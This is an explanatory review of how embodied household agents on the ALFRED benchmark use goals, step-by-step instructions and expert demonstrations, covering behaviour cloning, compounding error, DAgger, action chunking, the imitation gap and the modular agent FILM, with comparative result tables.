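# Expert Trajectories and Step-by-Step Instructions for Embodied Agents: What They Add and What They Cost

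## Goals, step-by-step instructions and demonstrations: what an agent can be given

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts through a body, either a physical robot or a simulated one in a virtual room. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra et al., 2022) explains that such agents differ from systems like image classifiers because each action affects the agent's own future state. An agent that slices the wrong apple must continue with that apple already sliced, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next.

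In embodied instruction following, a person states a task in ordinary language and an agent has to carry it out. The person must supply at least a high-level goal, a sentence that states only the result. Researchers often add expert trajectories, or demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a planning program completing the task, for the agent to learn from. They also add step-by-step instructions, which describe each stage of the task in order. Both take work to produce. The question of how much an agent needs them became more pressing in 2021, when the agent FILM set the best score on ALFRED (Shridhar, Thomason and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, without using either.

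### One task in three forms

*FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the task with the instruction "Put a heated apple on the counter." One way to succeed takes five interactions: pick up the apple, put it in the microwave, switch the microwave on and off, pick the apple up again, and place it on the countertop. Between interactions, the agent has to move around the kitchen and find things. It sees a colour image from a forward-facing camera and outputs one command at a time. *Embodied BERT* (Suglia, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists twelve commands, five for movement (such as turn left and move forward) and seven for handling objects (such as pick up and slice). For each handling command, the agent must also mark the pixels of the target object.

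Handling objects is much easier in ALFRED than in a real kitchen. As Deitke and colleagues point out, ALFRED leaves out closing a gripper around an apple. "Pickup" is a single command that works if the agent is looking at the object from within 1.5 metres. The difficulty lies in understanding the instruction, finding the objects and doing things in the right order, so a good score is poor evidence of dexterity.

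The table below shows the apple task in all three forms. The step-by-step instructions are shortened from an ALFRED example in *HELPER-X* (2024), a paper on a household agent that uses a language model. In the original example, the apple ended up in a black bin; the last row of the table replaces the bin with the counter.

| High-level goal | Step-by-step instructions | Expert trajectory |
|---|---|---|
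| Put a heated apple on the counter | 1. Turn around and go to the kitchen island | Turns and forward moves |
| | 2. Pick up the apple by the gold plate | Pick up apple |
| | 3. Go around the island to the stove and face the microwave above it | Turns, forward moves, look up |
| | 4. Heat the apple in the microwave and take it out | Open microwave, put apple in, close, switch on, switch off, open, pick up apple, close |
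| | 5. Turn left at the fridge and face the island | Turns and forward moves |
| | 6. Put the apple on the counter | Put apple on countertop |

The seven-word goal does not mention the microwave. The sentences in the middle column add the order of the stages and some landmarks. The trajectory adds every command, the camera images from the expert's route, and the pixels of each object the expert handled. Suglia and colleagues describe an index in ALFRED that links each sentence to its part of the trajectory and to a subtask in the planning program's notation, such as "slice, apple". Many agents also learn from these subtask labels.

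### Guidance in training and guidance in use

Min and colleagues call both trajectories and step-by-step instructions "sequential guidance". But an agent receives the two at different times, which affects what they cost.

Researchers use thousands of recorded trajectories to train a policy, the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the agent's camera images and instructions into its next action. Once trained, the agent does not receive a recording of the apple task. A recording from another kitchen would not help, because repeating its turns and forward moves would take the agent into a wall.

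An agent that follows step-by-step instructions usually learns from them in training and then needs a new set for every task. In the setting that Suglia and colleagues describe, the agent receives the goal and the full list of steps at the start of each episode, and their agent, Embodied BERT, learns to predict when to move on to the next sentence. In a home, someone would have to compose six sentences to get one apple heated, and would have to know that the microwave is above the stove.

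An agent can therefore have either kind of guidance without the other, and by late 2021 ALFRED had an example of every combination.

| | Receives step-by-step instructions in use | Receives only the goal in use |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from expert trajectories | ABP | HLSM |
| Did not learn from expert trajectories | FILM, with the steps as extra input | FILM |

ABP is an agent by Byeonghwi Kim and colleagues, and HLSM is one by Valts Blukis and colleagues. Only the two versions of FILM make a clean comparison, because they are the same agent with and without step-by-step instructions. ABP and FILM differ in almost every part of their design, so a gap between their scores doesn't measure the value of trajectories. FILM was trained without trajectories, but its language component still learned from ALFRED's labels for task types and objects, and its vision component from images of the training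 rooms.

### What ALFRED contains

Shridhar and colleagues used a planning program to produce about 8,000 demonstrations in 120 simulated rooms. People then watched the recordings and described them in about 25,000 directives, each consisting of a goal sentence and a list of steps. Each demonstration has roughly three directives, and each directive counts as a separate episode, so papers refer to some 20,000 training episodes even though these come from far fewer distinct recordings.

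The tasks come in seven types: put an object somewhere, put two of them there, stack one object in another and place both, examine an object under a lamp, and clean, heat or cool an object before placing it. Demonstrations average about 50 actions, and Min and colleagues note that many exceed 70.

The expert in those figures is very efficient because the planning program has a full description of the room, including the position of every object. It goes straight to the apple, so the demonstrations contain no searching. The agent has a camera and has to look around, and many agents that learn from these demonstrations must search in every new room.

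Anyone can run the planning program again to get more recordings. According to ALFRED's *Data Generation* page, many attempts fail, and the script throws those away. The new demonstrations also come without instructions written by people. In this simulator, then, generating more trajectories takes computing time, but people have to write any additional instructions. This difference is specific to simulation, because a physical robot has no planner with complete knowledge of the room and often needs a person to steer it through each demonstration.

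ALFRED splits its validation and test episodes between seen rooms, which also appear in the training data, and unseen rooms, which don't. There are 820 validation and 1,533 test episodes in seen rooms, and 821 validation and 1,529 test episodes in unseen rooms. The unseen validation set covers only four rooms (one kitchen, one living room, one bedroom and one bathroom), so small differences in scores on it may not be reliable.

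For the test sets, teams upload the sequence of actions their agent took to the ALFRED leaderboard server, which replays the actions and scores seen and unseen rooms separately. The leaderboard ranks teams by their success in unseen rooms.

### How ALFRED scores a run

Success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the whole task, so finishing four subtasks out of five earns no credit. An episode also fails if the agent runs past 1,000 steps or reaches the limit of ten failed actions.

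Goal-condition success gives partial credit by measuring the share of required conditions that hold at the end of the episode. For the task of putting a clean pan on a countertop, Min and colleagues list three conditions: a pan is clean, a pan is on a countertop, and a clean pan is on a countertop. The apple task has the same form, with "hot" in place of "clean".

ALFRED also reports a path-length-weighted version of each score, which multiplies the result of an episode by

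expert's path length ÷ agent's path length.

Suppose an agent attempts the apple task four times. The apple starts on a dining table, and the expert needs 60 actions each time.

| What happened | Agent's actions | Success | Conditions met | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot apple on the counter | 120 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.50 |
| Hot apple on the counter, after a long search | 240 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.25 |
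| Hot apple still in the microwave | 240 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 0.25 |
| Apple never found | 1,000 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0.06 |

The success rate is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Goal-condition success is (1 + 1 + ⅓ + 0) ÷ 4, or about 58%. With path weighting, the success rate drops to (0.50 + 0.25) ÷ 4, or about 19%, and goal-condition success drops to about 21%.

The weighting penalizes agents heavily because it compares their paths with those of an expert that never had to search. ABP completes 15.43% of the test tasks in unseen rooms, but its weighted success rate there is 1.08%. Even when it succeeds, its path is typically many times longer than the expert's, probably partly because it looks in several directions and every turn counts as an action. A homeowner might not mind an agent that looks around a lot, so the unweighted rate is more useful for most comparisons of guidance.

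### What the dispute is about

Sequential guidance takes labour to produce, and agents that rely on it can do much worse in unfamiliar rooms. ABP's success rate is 44.55% in seen test rooms, nearly three times its rate in unseen ones. Min and colleagues find the same pattern in several other agents that use step-by-step instructions. They argue that such agents would excel if someone could train them in the household where they will work, with trajectories and several sets of instructions for that household. They consider it more realistic and cheaper to train an agent once in a central place and then send it into homes it has never seen.

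ABP's drop in unseen rooms is hard to attribute to guidance alone. HLSM also learned from trajectories, but its success rate falls only from 25.11% in seen rooms to 16.29% in unseen ones, so learning from trajectories does not by itself lead to a drop as steep as ABP's. HLSM differs from ABP in at least two relevant ways: it takes no step-by-step instructions, and it builds a lasting map of the room as it moves. Either could explain its smaller drop, so the comparison does not show how much of ABP's drop comes from the instructions.

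Guidance, however, carries information that a goal lacks. When the expert turns and walks, ALFRED's trajectory contains only the movement commands, not the destination. Because each stretch of movement lines up with a sentence and a subtask, Suglia and colleagues could work out the destination (a sink, say) and train their agent to predict it at every step along the way. A goal sentence alone would not have given them those labels. FILM's success rate in unseen test rooms also rises from 24.46% to 26.49% when it receives step-by-step instructions in addition to the goal.

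Much of the disagreement depends on which information the agent is missing. Some information is the same in every home, such as the fact that a microwave can heat an apple but its door has to be shut first. An agent needs to acquire this only once, and it doesn't have to come from demonstrations. Min and colleagues wrote out the order of subtasks for all seven ALFRED task types by hand in less than twenty minutes, although a real household would soon need more than seven. Other information may be true of only one kitchen, such as that the apple is by the gold plate and the microwave is above the stove. Demonstrations from the training rooms can't supply this, however many there are, so either someone who knows the kitchen has to tell the agent each time or the agent has to go and look.

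## How agents learn from expert trajectories, and where copying fails

Agents usually learn from expert trajectories through behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The policy receives the situation the expert was in and learns to predict what the expert did next.

### The objective and one training step

Write oₜ for what the agent perceives at step t, aₜ for the action the expert took there, and π(aₜ | oₜ) for the probability that the policy gives to that action. Behaviour cloning looks for the network weights that make this sum, over every step of every demonstration, as small as possible:

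− Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

If the expert turned left, the step adds about 0.11 to the sum when the policy gave turning left a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gave a probability of 0.1. The formula doesn't measure whether the apple ended up hot.

Pashevich, Schmid and Sun (2021), in *Episodic Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trained an ALFRED agent this way. In each training step, the network receives eight demonstrations, each with the written instructions and all the camera images and actions from the expert's run. A mask hides later images and actions, so the network predicts the sixth action from the instructions, the first six images and the first five actions. It predicts every action of a demonstration in a single pass. The training program compares these predictions with the expert's actions, adds up the losses, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the total.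 For actions that handle an object, the network also predicts the type of object, and a separate image model marks its pixels. The full training run takes 75,000 training steps.

In use, the agent predicts an action, carries it out, receives a new camera image and predicts again. The images and past actions it predicts from now come from its own run, including its mistakes, whereas in training they all came from the expert's run.

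In one experiment by Pashevich and colleagues, the network completed 33.8% of validation tasks in seen rooms when it could look back at only its most recent action, but 27.1% when it could look back at all its past actions. They suggest that the network overfits to the demonstrations, or that this is a known problem in which extra information makes an imitator worse. An expert who is walking forward usually keeps walking forward, so past actions predict the next one well in the recordings. They are a much worse guide when the agent has just walked the wrong way.

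### Compounding error

Suppose the apple task takes 50 steps, a single wrong action ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A policy that picks the right action 99% of the time then has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of success. For a 100-step task, the chance is 37%. At 95% accuracy, the policy completes the 50-step task only 8% of the time.

Real mistakes aren't independent, and many of them are harmless. An agent that turns left when it should have turned right can turn back. But a wrong turn can also lead to more wrong turns, because the camera now shows a part of the room the expert never walked through, where the policy may be far less accurate than 99%. This rise in the error rate after the agent leaves the expert's path is called compounding error.

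Results from Pashevich and colleagues allow a rough check of the assumption that subtasks fail independently. They replayed the expert's actions up to the start of a subtask, handed control to the agent, and recorded whether it completed the subtask. In unseen rooms it did so 59.6% of the time. Tasks have 6.5 subtasks on average, and 0.596 to the power of 6.5 is 3.5%, close to the 3.2% of whole tasks that the agent completed. In seen rooms the same calculation gives 19%, but the agent completed 33.8%, presumably because its failures cluster in the harder tasks. Clustering raises the success rate and drifting off the expert's path lowers it. These effects may offset each other in unseen rooms, so the close match there doesn't rule out drift.

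In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on how bad the drift can get. Let T be the number of steps, let ε be the policy's error rate in the situations that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The policy's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

T²ε.

At each of T steps, the agent has a chance of at most ε of making its first mistake. In the worst case, it never recovers and makes a mistake at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most εT². With 50 steps and a 1% error rate, this limit is 25, or half the episode. If the agent recovered from every mistake immediately, the expected number would be 0.5. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the limit, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points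 to problems in which mistakes do grow this fast.

Their remedy, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the places where the learner ends up:

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

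After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate over the situations the learners reached and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant, and doubling the task length T only doubles the limit. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the improvement disappears. In ALFRED, for example, an agent can easily undo a wrong turn but can't undo slicing the wrong apple.

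DAgger also needs an expert who can be consulted during training. In simulation, a path-finding program can often fill this role using only computing time. A person would have to say, frame by frame, what they would have done in thousands of awkward situations created by the agent's policy. Most researchers still train on fixed recordings.

### When plain cloning is enough

The T²ε limit takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start instead from the number of demonstrations and find that the penalty for long tasks can disappear even if the agent never queries the expert.

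They analyze whole trajectories, asking whether the policy would have departed from an expert's run at any point. Up to the first departure, agent and expert are in the same situations, so the chance of a departure is the same on the expert's runs as on the agent's own. Training with the logarithmic loss given above reduces this chance in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, regardless of the task's length. For a task that either succeeds or fails, a given number of demonstrations therefore provides the same guarantee at 500 steps as at 50. In the 60% calculation, accuracy stayed at 99% however long the task was. Under these conditions it can rise with length, because longer demonstrations also contain more labelled steps.

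The conditions are strict. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. The policy must use the same weights at every step, or at least its complexity must not grow with the length of the task. Some setting of the weights must also reproduce the expert exactly. When these conditions hold, Foster and colleagues show that no method that queries the expert, including DAgger, can do better than cloning in general. They also cloned experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and the clones did not fall further behind the experts as episodes got longer.

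For ALFRED, only the last condition is doubtful. The Episodic Transformer uses the same weights at every step, but the planning program that produced the demonstrations used a list of object positions to choose its actions. No policy that works from camera images can reproduce those choices exactly, whatever its weights.

### Continuous actions, and predicting several at once

A policy in ALFRED can match the expert's command perfectly because commands come from a short list, but a robot arm moves by real-valued amounts, so its policy will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out.

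The proof constructs a worst case with two systems that the learner can't distinguish using its demonstrations. Corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other, so the learner risks amplifying its own errors however it imitates the expert. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, but the policies cloned from its expert showed no such growth in errors.

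The result applies to smooth policies that choose one action at a time from the current state, with at most some random noise that is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues find ways around it. One is to use diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise and can have randomness that varies from state to state. Another is to use demonstrations that spread out enough around the expert's usual path, and then even simple cloning works. If the physical system is unstable, however, no algorithm that learns only from ordinary expert recordings can avoid exponentially growing error in the worst case.

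Another way to limit compounding errors is action chunking, in which the policy predicts the next several actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before taking another observation. Nearly all large robot policies now do this. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially, provided that the system is stable while the robot carries out fixed commands. They argue that this is realistic for an arm that receives target positions, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards each target. For systems without this property, they recommend adding random noise to the expert's movements during recording, so that the demonstrations include recoveries. This takes one round of data collection,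 whereas DAgger takes many, but the expert must be able to recover from the disturbances.

Measurements in simulation give little support to the stability assumption. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) slightly changed a single action at many points in twelve manipulation tasks and tracked whether the deviation grew or shrank. At most points the result was unclear. Where it was clear, the deviation grew more often than it shrank. In human demonstrations of picking up a can, one of the easier tasks, the median growth rate was 0.009 per step, which would enlarge an error by about a quarter over 24 steps. On Square, a task that demands more precision, the rate was 0.017, which would enlarge an error by about half over the same number of steps. Giving the policy a new observation after every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage.

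Chunking still works well, so something else must be contributing. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a delayed policy, which chooses one action at every step from an observation made several steps earlier. The table gives success rates on simulated tasks with human demonstrations. Libero-90 is a set of 90 tasks, and Square and Tool Hang are individual precision tasks from the Robomimic benchmark.

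| | One action, current observation | Chunk of actions | One action, older observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy chooses a new action at every step and does even better than chunking. Chunking's benefit there therefore can't come mainly from giving the agent fewer decisions to get wrong, which is a common explanation. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation helps because it predates the latest errors and so looks more like the demonstrations. It also helps the policy reproduce human habits. People opening a drawer, for example, tend to pause for several steps once they reach the handle, and the current image alone doesn't show how long the policy has already waited.

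On Tool Hang, the delay recovers only about half of the benefit. The rest seems to come from variety, because a network trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many different earlier observations, which makes it somewhat like an ensemble of slightly different policies. When Lazzati and colleagues used such a network to choose one action at a time, with a random delay at each step, success on Tool Hang rose to 71.8%.

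### The imitation gap

DAgger and chunking both deal with a learner that strays from the expert's path. ALFRED has a further problem because the planner that Shridhar and colleagues used had the position of every object, and the agent doesn't. This problem would remain even if the learner never strayed by accident.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the expert's policy and the learner's the imitation gap. They show that a perfectly trained imitator ends up with an average:

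learner's policy at observation o = average of the expert's policy over all situations that produce o.

Suppose the apple can't be seen from the kitchen door, and it was to the left in half of the training episodes and to the right in the other half. The expert knew where the apple was, so it went left half the time and right half the time. The learner receives the same image in both cases, so it gives each direction a probability of 50%. More demonstrations only make that estimate more precise. DAgger-style queries to the expert don't help either, because the expert's answers still depend on the apple's location, which the learner can't see.

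A corridor example from the same work shows how much this can slow an agent down. The agent starts in the middle, the goal is at one end, and the agent can see only one cell in each direction. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight there, which takes 10 steps if there are ten cells on each side. Without that information, the best strategy is to pick a direction, walk until the end is visible, and turn round if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The averaged policy moves left or right at random at every step until it comes within sight of an end. That takes 91 steps on average, even though the learner has copied the expert as well as it could.

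An agent that conditions on its own past moves could do better by choosing a direction at random and sticking to it, but half of the time it would arrive at the wrong end. The expert never went there, so no demonstration shows what to do. The gap can therefore also lead a learner into the unfamiliar situations in which errors compound.

Imitation can also keep an agent from finding a safe option. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent chooses among four doors. One always gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the agent can find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every time. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The imitator, which can't tell these doors apart, opens one of the three at random, averages −0.67, and never tries the code.

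The effect also shows up in simulated homes. When an agent had to find an object of a given type, it succeeded 13.6% of the time after imitating a shortest-path expert and 31.6% after learning by trial and error from a reward. In a second task, the agent received the coordinates of its destination, so it had much more of the expert's information, and success rates were 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for trial and error. The two tasks ran in different simulators, so the contrast isn't a clean test, but it is what the averaging result would predict. Weihs and colleagues' own method switches between imitation and reward according to how well the learner can reproduce the expert's choice.

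### Demonstrations that include the search

If the problem is that the expert never has to search, an obvious remedy is to use an expert that does. For *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to steer a virtual robot through scans of real homes, following instructions such as "Find and go to chair". The workers had only the robot's camera view, with no map and none of the depth and position readings that the trained agent would get.

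For comparison, the researchers used a program to generate shortest paths to the same kinds of objects. These paths are much shorter than human searches, so they generated over three times as many to make the total number of steps roughly equal. They then trained agents on each set by behaviour cloning and tested them in homes not in the training data.

| | Human demonstrations | Shortest paths |
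|---|---|---|
| Number of demonstrations | 35,000 | 114,000 |
| Average length | 243 steps | 67 steps |
| Total | 8.4 million steps | 7.6 million steps |
| Area of the home covered per demonstration | 17.9% | 4.6% |
| Success rate of the trained agent | 31.6% | 4.4% |

The agent that learned from people also peeked into rooms far more often (19.6% against 3.0%) and covered about five times as much of the home. On a harder task, which required finding an object, carrying it and placing it somewhere, human demonstrations led to 17.5% success with new object positions in familiar homes and 8.3% in new homes. Shortest paths led to 1.7% and 0.2%.

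This is strong evidence against using shortest paths as training data for search, at least with this kind of agent. The imitation gap may not be the whole reason, though. People wander, overshoot and double back, so their recordings also include more of the odd positions a learner may end up in, which would reduce compounding error too. Even with twice as many human demonstrations, the agent's success rate rose only to 35.4%, compared with 93.7% for people.

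*SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) is a clear counterexample. It trained an agent in simulation only on shortest paths to objects, yet the agent explored, avoided obstacles and backtracked in new environments. The agent then found a houseplant in a real building without further training. The averaging result may explain this, because the average of the expert's actions can still be a useful guide. If the learner is in a bathroom and the target is a sofa, nearly every shortest path in the training data leads out through the door, so following the average is sensible. When the learner can infer from its observations where the target probably is, copying an expert that never searches can still produce something like a search. Habitat-Web's object-search comparison used a fairly simple recurrent network and 56 training homes, which may have been too little to learn such regularities.

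Hiding information from experts can also make them search. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), people demonstrated a maze game with part of their view hidden, and a real robot task of fitting a peg into a hole whose shape they couldn't see. They explored more than fully informed experts, and policies cloned from them did better on new mazes and new pegs. The blindfold has to be designed for each task, though. People don't explore if it hides too little, and they move almost at random if it hides too much.

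ALFRED's planner could also work without access to an object's position until the object comes into view. It would then need a method for deciding where to look for, say, an apple, and a program with that method could already do much of what the demonstrations were meant to teach.

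## Agents that follow a goal without expert trajectories

When Shridhar and colleagues released ALFRED, the network they had trained on its demonstrations completed very few whole tasks. They suggested that agents with more structure, such as separate modules and explicit planning, might do better. FILM is a modular agent of this kind. Separate neural networks handle language, mapping and search, while a hand-written program chooses every movement. No part of FILM learns to copy an expert's actions.

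### One task, four parts

One of the examples that Min and colleagues use is "Put a large clean knife on the counter." Before the agent moves, FILM turns this sentence into a list of subtasks. It does so with several copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, which Min and colleagues fine-tuned as classifiers. One classifier picks the task type from ALFRED's seven, here "clean and place". The others fill in four arguments: the object to pick up (a knife), the place where it ends up (a countertop), whether the agent has to slice it (no), and any movable container it goes into, such as a cup (none). Each task type has a hand-written template with blanks for these arguments. For the knife, the completed template is:

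1. Pick up the knife
2. Put it in the sink basin
3. Turn the tap on
4. Turn the tap off
5. Pick up the knife
6. Put it on the countertop

If a task involves slicing, FILM adds three subtasks at the start: pick up a knife, slice the object, and put the knife in the sink to free the agent's hand. The templates have no blank for size or colour. If the map shows two knives, the agent goes to the closer one.

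FILM builds a map as the agent moves. For each camera image, one network predicts the distance to every pixel and another outlines and names the objects. FILM uses these predictions to place each pixel at a point in space, then flattens the points into a floor plan of 240 × 240 cells. Each cell is 5 cm wide, so the plan covers 12 by 12 metres. With the camera level, a pixel showing a point 2 metres ahead and 20 degrees to the right lands 40 cells in front of the agent and about 15 cells to its right. The map has a layer for each of 28 kinds of "receptacle", such as tables, sinks and shelves, one for every other object in the subtask list, one for obstacles and one for explored space. Objects stay on the map after they go out of view.

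All of this requires the agent to know its own position. *Learning to Act with Affordance-Aware Multimodal Neural SLAM* (2022) explains that this is easy in ALFRED, where the agent can work out its position from its own commands because every step forward covers exactly 0.25 metres and every turn is exactly 90 degrees. A physical robot's wheels can slip, so its commands don't reliably give its position.

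Suppose the map now shows a countertop, a sink and a fridge, but no knife. Small objects are hard to detect from across a room, so the search network uses the receptacles to predict where the knife might be. It divides the map into an 8 × 8 grid of squares, each 1.5 metres wide, and gives every square a probability. FILM draws one square at random according to these probabilities, and the agent heads for it. If the knife hasn't appeared on the map after 25 steps, FILM draws again.

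To train the search network, Min and colleagues let the agent roam the training rooms without it. Every 25 steps they saved the map of receptacles together with the true location of the object the agent was looking for. Training minimises this sum over the 64 squares:

Σ p(c) log [p(c) / q(c)]

Here q(c) is the probability the network gives to square c, and p(c) is the target, which is spread evenly over the squares that contain the object. If there is one knife, a network that gives every square the same probability has a loss of 4.16. A network that gives the correct square a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39.

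The labels contain information that the agent won't have, just as an all-knowing expert's actions do. But here, averaging over possible locations is useful. If the knife is equally likely to be on either of two counters, the right prediction is 50% for each. FILM then sends the agent towards one of them for 25 steps instead of choosing again at every step.

The movement program takes the closest knife on the map as its goal, or the search square if the map has no knife. It plans a route with the Fast Marching Method, an algorithm that calculates the travel distance from the goal outwards to every free cell. The agent then turns or steps to reduce that distance. Min and colleagues didn't train a policy for this because Chaplot, one of FILM's developers, had found in earlier work with other colleagues that the algorithm did as well as a learned policy.

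The agent stops about 0.65 metres from the goal. It turns through four directions with the camera level and then four with the camera tilted down, until the knife is in view. If the knife is within reach but off-centre, the agent sidesteps. Otherwise it issues the "pick up" command, and FILM checks whether the camera image has changed. If it has, the pickup worked, and the program moves on to the sink.

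### What FILM still has to be taught

FILM depends on several other kinds of supervision.

| What FILM needs | What it is for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task type and arguments for each training instruction | Training the language classifiers | ALFRED's annotations |
| Outline and name of each object in an image | Training the segmentation network | The simulator |
| True distance to each pixel | Training the depth network | The simulator |
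| True locations of objects | Training the search network | The simulator |
| Seven task templates | Ordering the subtasks | Written by hand |

The images could be collected without an expert's run. According to FILM's code repository, Min and colleagues ran FILM itself with perfect vision and random search destinations. At randomly chosen steps, the agent looked around and saved images from several camera angles, along with the correct outlines and distances.

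FILM still draws indirectly on the demonstrations. Its depth network started from HLSM's, which Blukis, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *A Persistent Spatial Semantic Representation for High-level Natural Language Instruction Execution*, trained on images from ALFRED's expert trajectories. Min and colleagues then fine-tuned it on their own images.

The later *Embodied Concept Learner* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough estimate of how much the labels for vision contribute. It describes a similar agent that uses no labelled outlines or true distances. The agent learns what a knife looks like by matching the words of each subtask to regions of the demonstration images, and it learns depth from how the view changes as the camera moves. It completed 9.03% of test tasks in unseen rooms. Training on true distances raised the figure to 17.24%, and adding labelled outlines raised it to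 23.68%, close to the result for FILM without its search network. Demonstrations could therefore partly replace the labels, but more than half of the 23.68% success rate came from the labels.

This also explains why *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) lists FILM as "Supervised" in its results table. The paper presents an ALFRED agent whose planner is a general-purpose language model, and it groups FILM with methods trained on "large-scale instruction-trajectory pairs". Taken literally, that description is wrong for FILM, which never learned to reproduce a trajectory. The paper's introduction is more precise and treats hand-designed action sequences as a separate way to reduce annotation.

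The label "Supervised" is fair for FILM, though, because the table sorts agents by how much labelled data from ALFRED they use. FILM's classifiers learned from the annotations of about 21,000 training episodes, whereas AtomTree's language model had no training on ALFRED. AtomTree's heading, "No labeled data required", is a little generous. The agent still uses the usual map-based controller for ALFRED, and Zhai and colleagues say only that this controller needs no additional *language-annotated* training data.

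### Seen and unseen rooms

A comparison between seen and unseen test rooms drew attention to FILM in 2021. The Episodic Transformer in the table is the version that Pashevich and colleagues trained with extra demonstrations and synthetic instructions.

| Agent | Learned from trajectories | Receives steps in use | Builds a map | Success, seen rooms | Success, unseen rooms | Unseen ÷ seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
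| Episodic Transformer | Yes | Yes | No | 38.42% | 8.57% | 0.22 |
| ABP | Yes | Yes | No | 44.55% | 15.43% | 0.35 |
| HLSM, as quoted by Min and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | 25.11% | 16.29% | 0.65 |
| HLSM, as reported by Blukis and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | 29.94% | 20.27% | 0.68 |
| FILM | No | No | Yes | 25.77% | 24.46% | 0.95 |

HLSM has two rows because its published scores differ. Min and colleagues compare FILM with the lower pair, which puts FILM ahead by 8.17 points in unseen rooms. Blukis and colleagues report the higher pair in their HLSM paper, and *Multi-Level Compositional Reasoning for Interactive Instruction Following*, by Bhambri, Kim and Choi, also uses it. Against those scores, FILM's lead in unseen rooms falls to 4.19 points, and HLSM leads by about the same amount in seen rooms.

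Of the agents in the table, ABP does best in seen rooms. Kim, Bhambri and colleagues (2021), in *Agent with the Big Picture*, designed it to look left, right, up and down as well as straight ahead. This gives it a wider view at each moment, but it keeps no lasting map.

Agents without maps do much better in rooms they saw in training than in new ones. Inoue and Ohashi (2022), in *Prompter*, suspect that some of these agents remember where the large furniture stands, since it doesn't move between training and testing. The path-weighted scores fit this explanation. In seen rooms, the Episodic Transformer keeps 72% of its success rate after weighting by path length (27.78 out of 38.42), so its routes there are nearly as short as the expert's. It keeps only 48% in unseen rooms. FILM keeps 40% in both, because its map is empty at the start of every episode, even in a room from the training set,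 and it has to search as much there as in a new one.

This is a disadvantage of FILM in a home where the furniture stays in place. A household robot would presumably keep its map from one day to the next, but ALFRED doesn't test that.

### How much is due to the map?

HLSM is the most useful agent for separating the effect of the map from the effect of expert trajectories, because it uses both. Its map is like FILM's, but it is three-dimensional and has coarser 25 cm cells.

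HiTUT, by Yichi Zhang and Joyce Chai, has no map. It learned from trajectories and can run on the goal alone, and when it did, it completed 18.41% of test tasks in seen rooms and 10.23% in unseen ones, according to Blukis and colleagues. HLSM, which had the same two kinds of guidance and a map, completed 29.94% and 20.27%. Bhambri and colleagues later trained an agent without a map that also received step-by-step instructions, and it completed 17.04% in unseen rooms, still fewer than HLSM. The agent with a map did better in each comparison, but the map was not the only difference between the agents.

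FILM and HLSM are fairly similar, even though only HLSM learns from expert trajectories. HLSM plans its routes with a fixed procedure, as FILM does, instead of cloning the expert's movements. Apart from vision, HLSM learned only which subtask comes next and where to stand when handling an object. FILM uses its templates to order the subtasks and a few distance rules to decide where to stand.

Min and colleagues tested one of these substitutions. They replaced FILM's seven templates, which took a few minutes to write, with a language model trained on thousands of annotated subtask sequences from ALFRED. FILM's success rate fell from 20.10% to 18.03% in unseen validation rooms and from 24.63% to 20.37% in seen rooms.

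Both teams also gave their agents perfect vision by replacing the networks' predicted distances and object outlines with the true ones from the simulator. The table gives success rates on the validation tasks.

| Vision | HLSM, seen | HLSM, unseen | FILM, seen | FILM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 29.6% | 18.3% | 24.63% | 20.10% |
| True distances | 29.6% | 20.1% | 26.59% | 30.73% |
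| True outlines | 36.2% | 34.7% | 34.02% | 29.35% |
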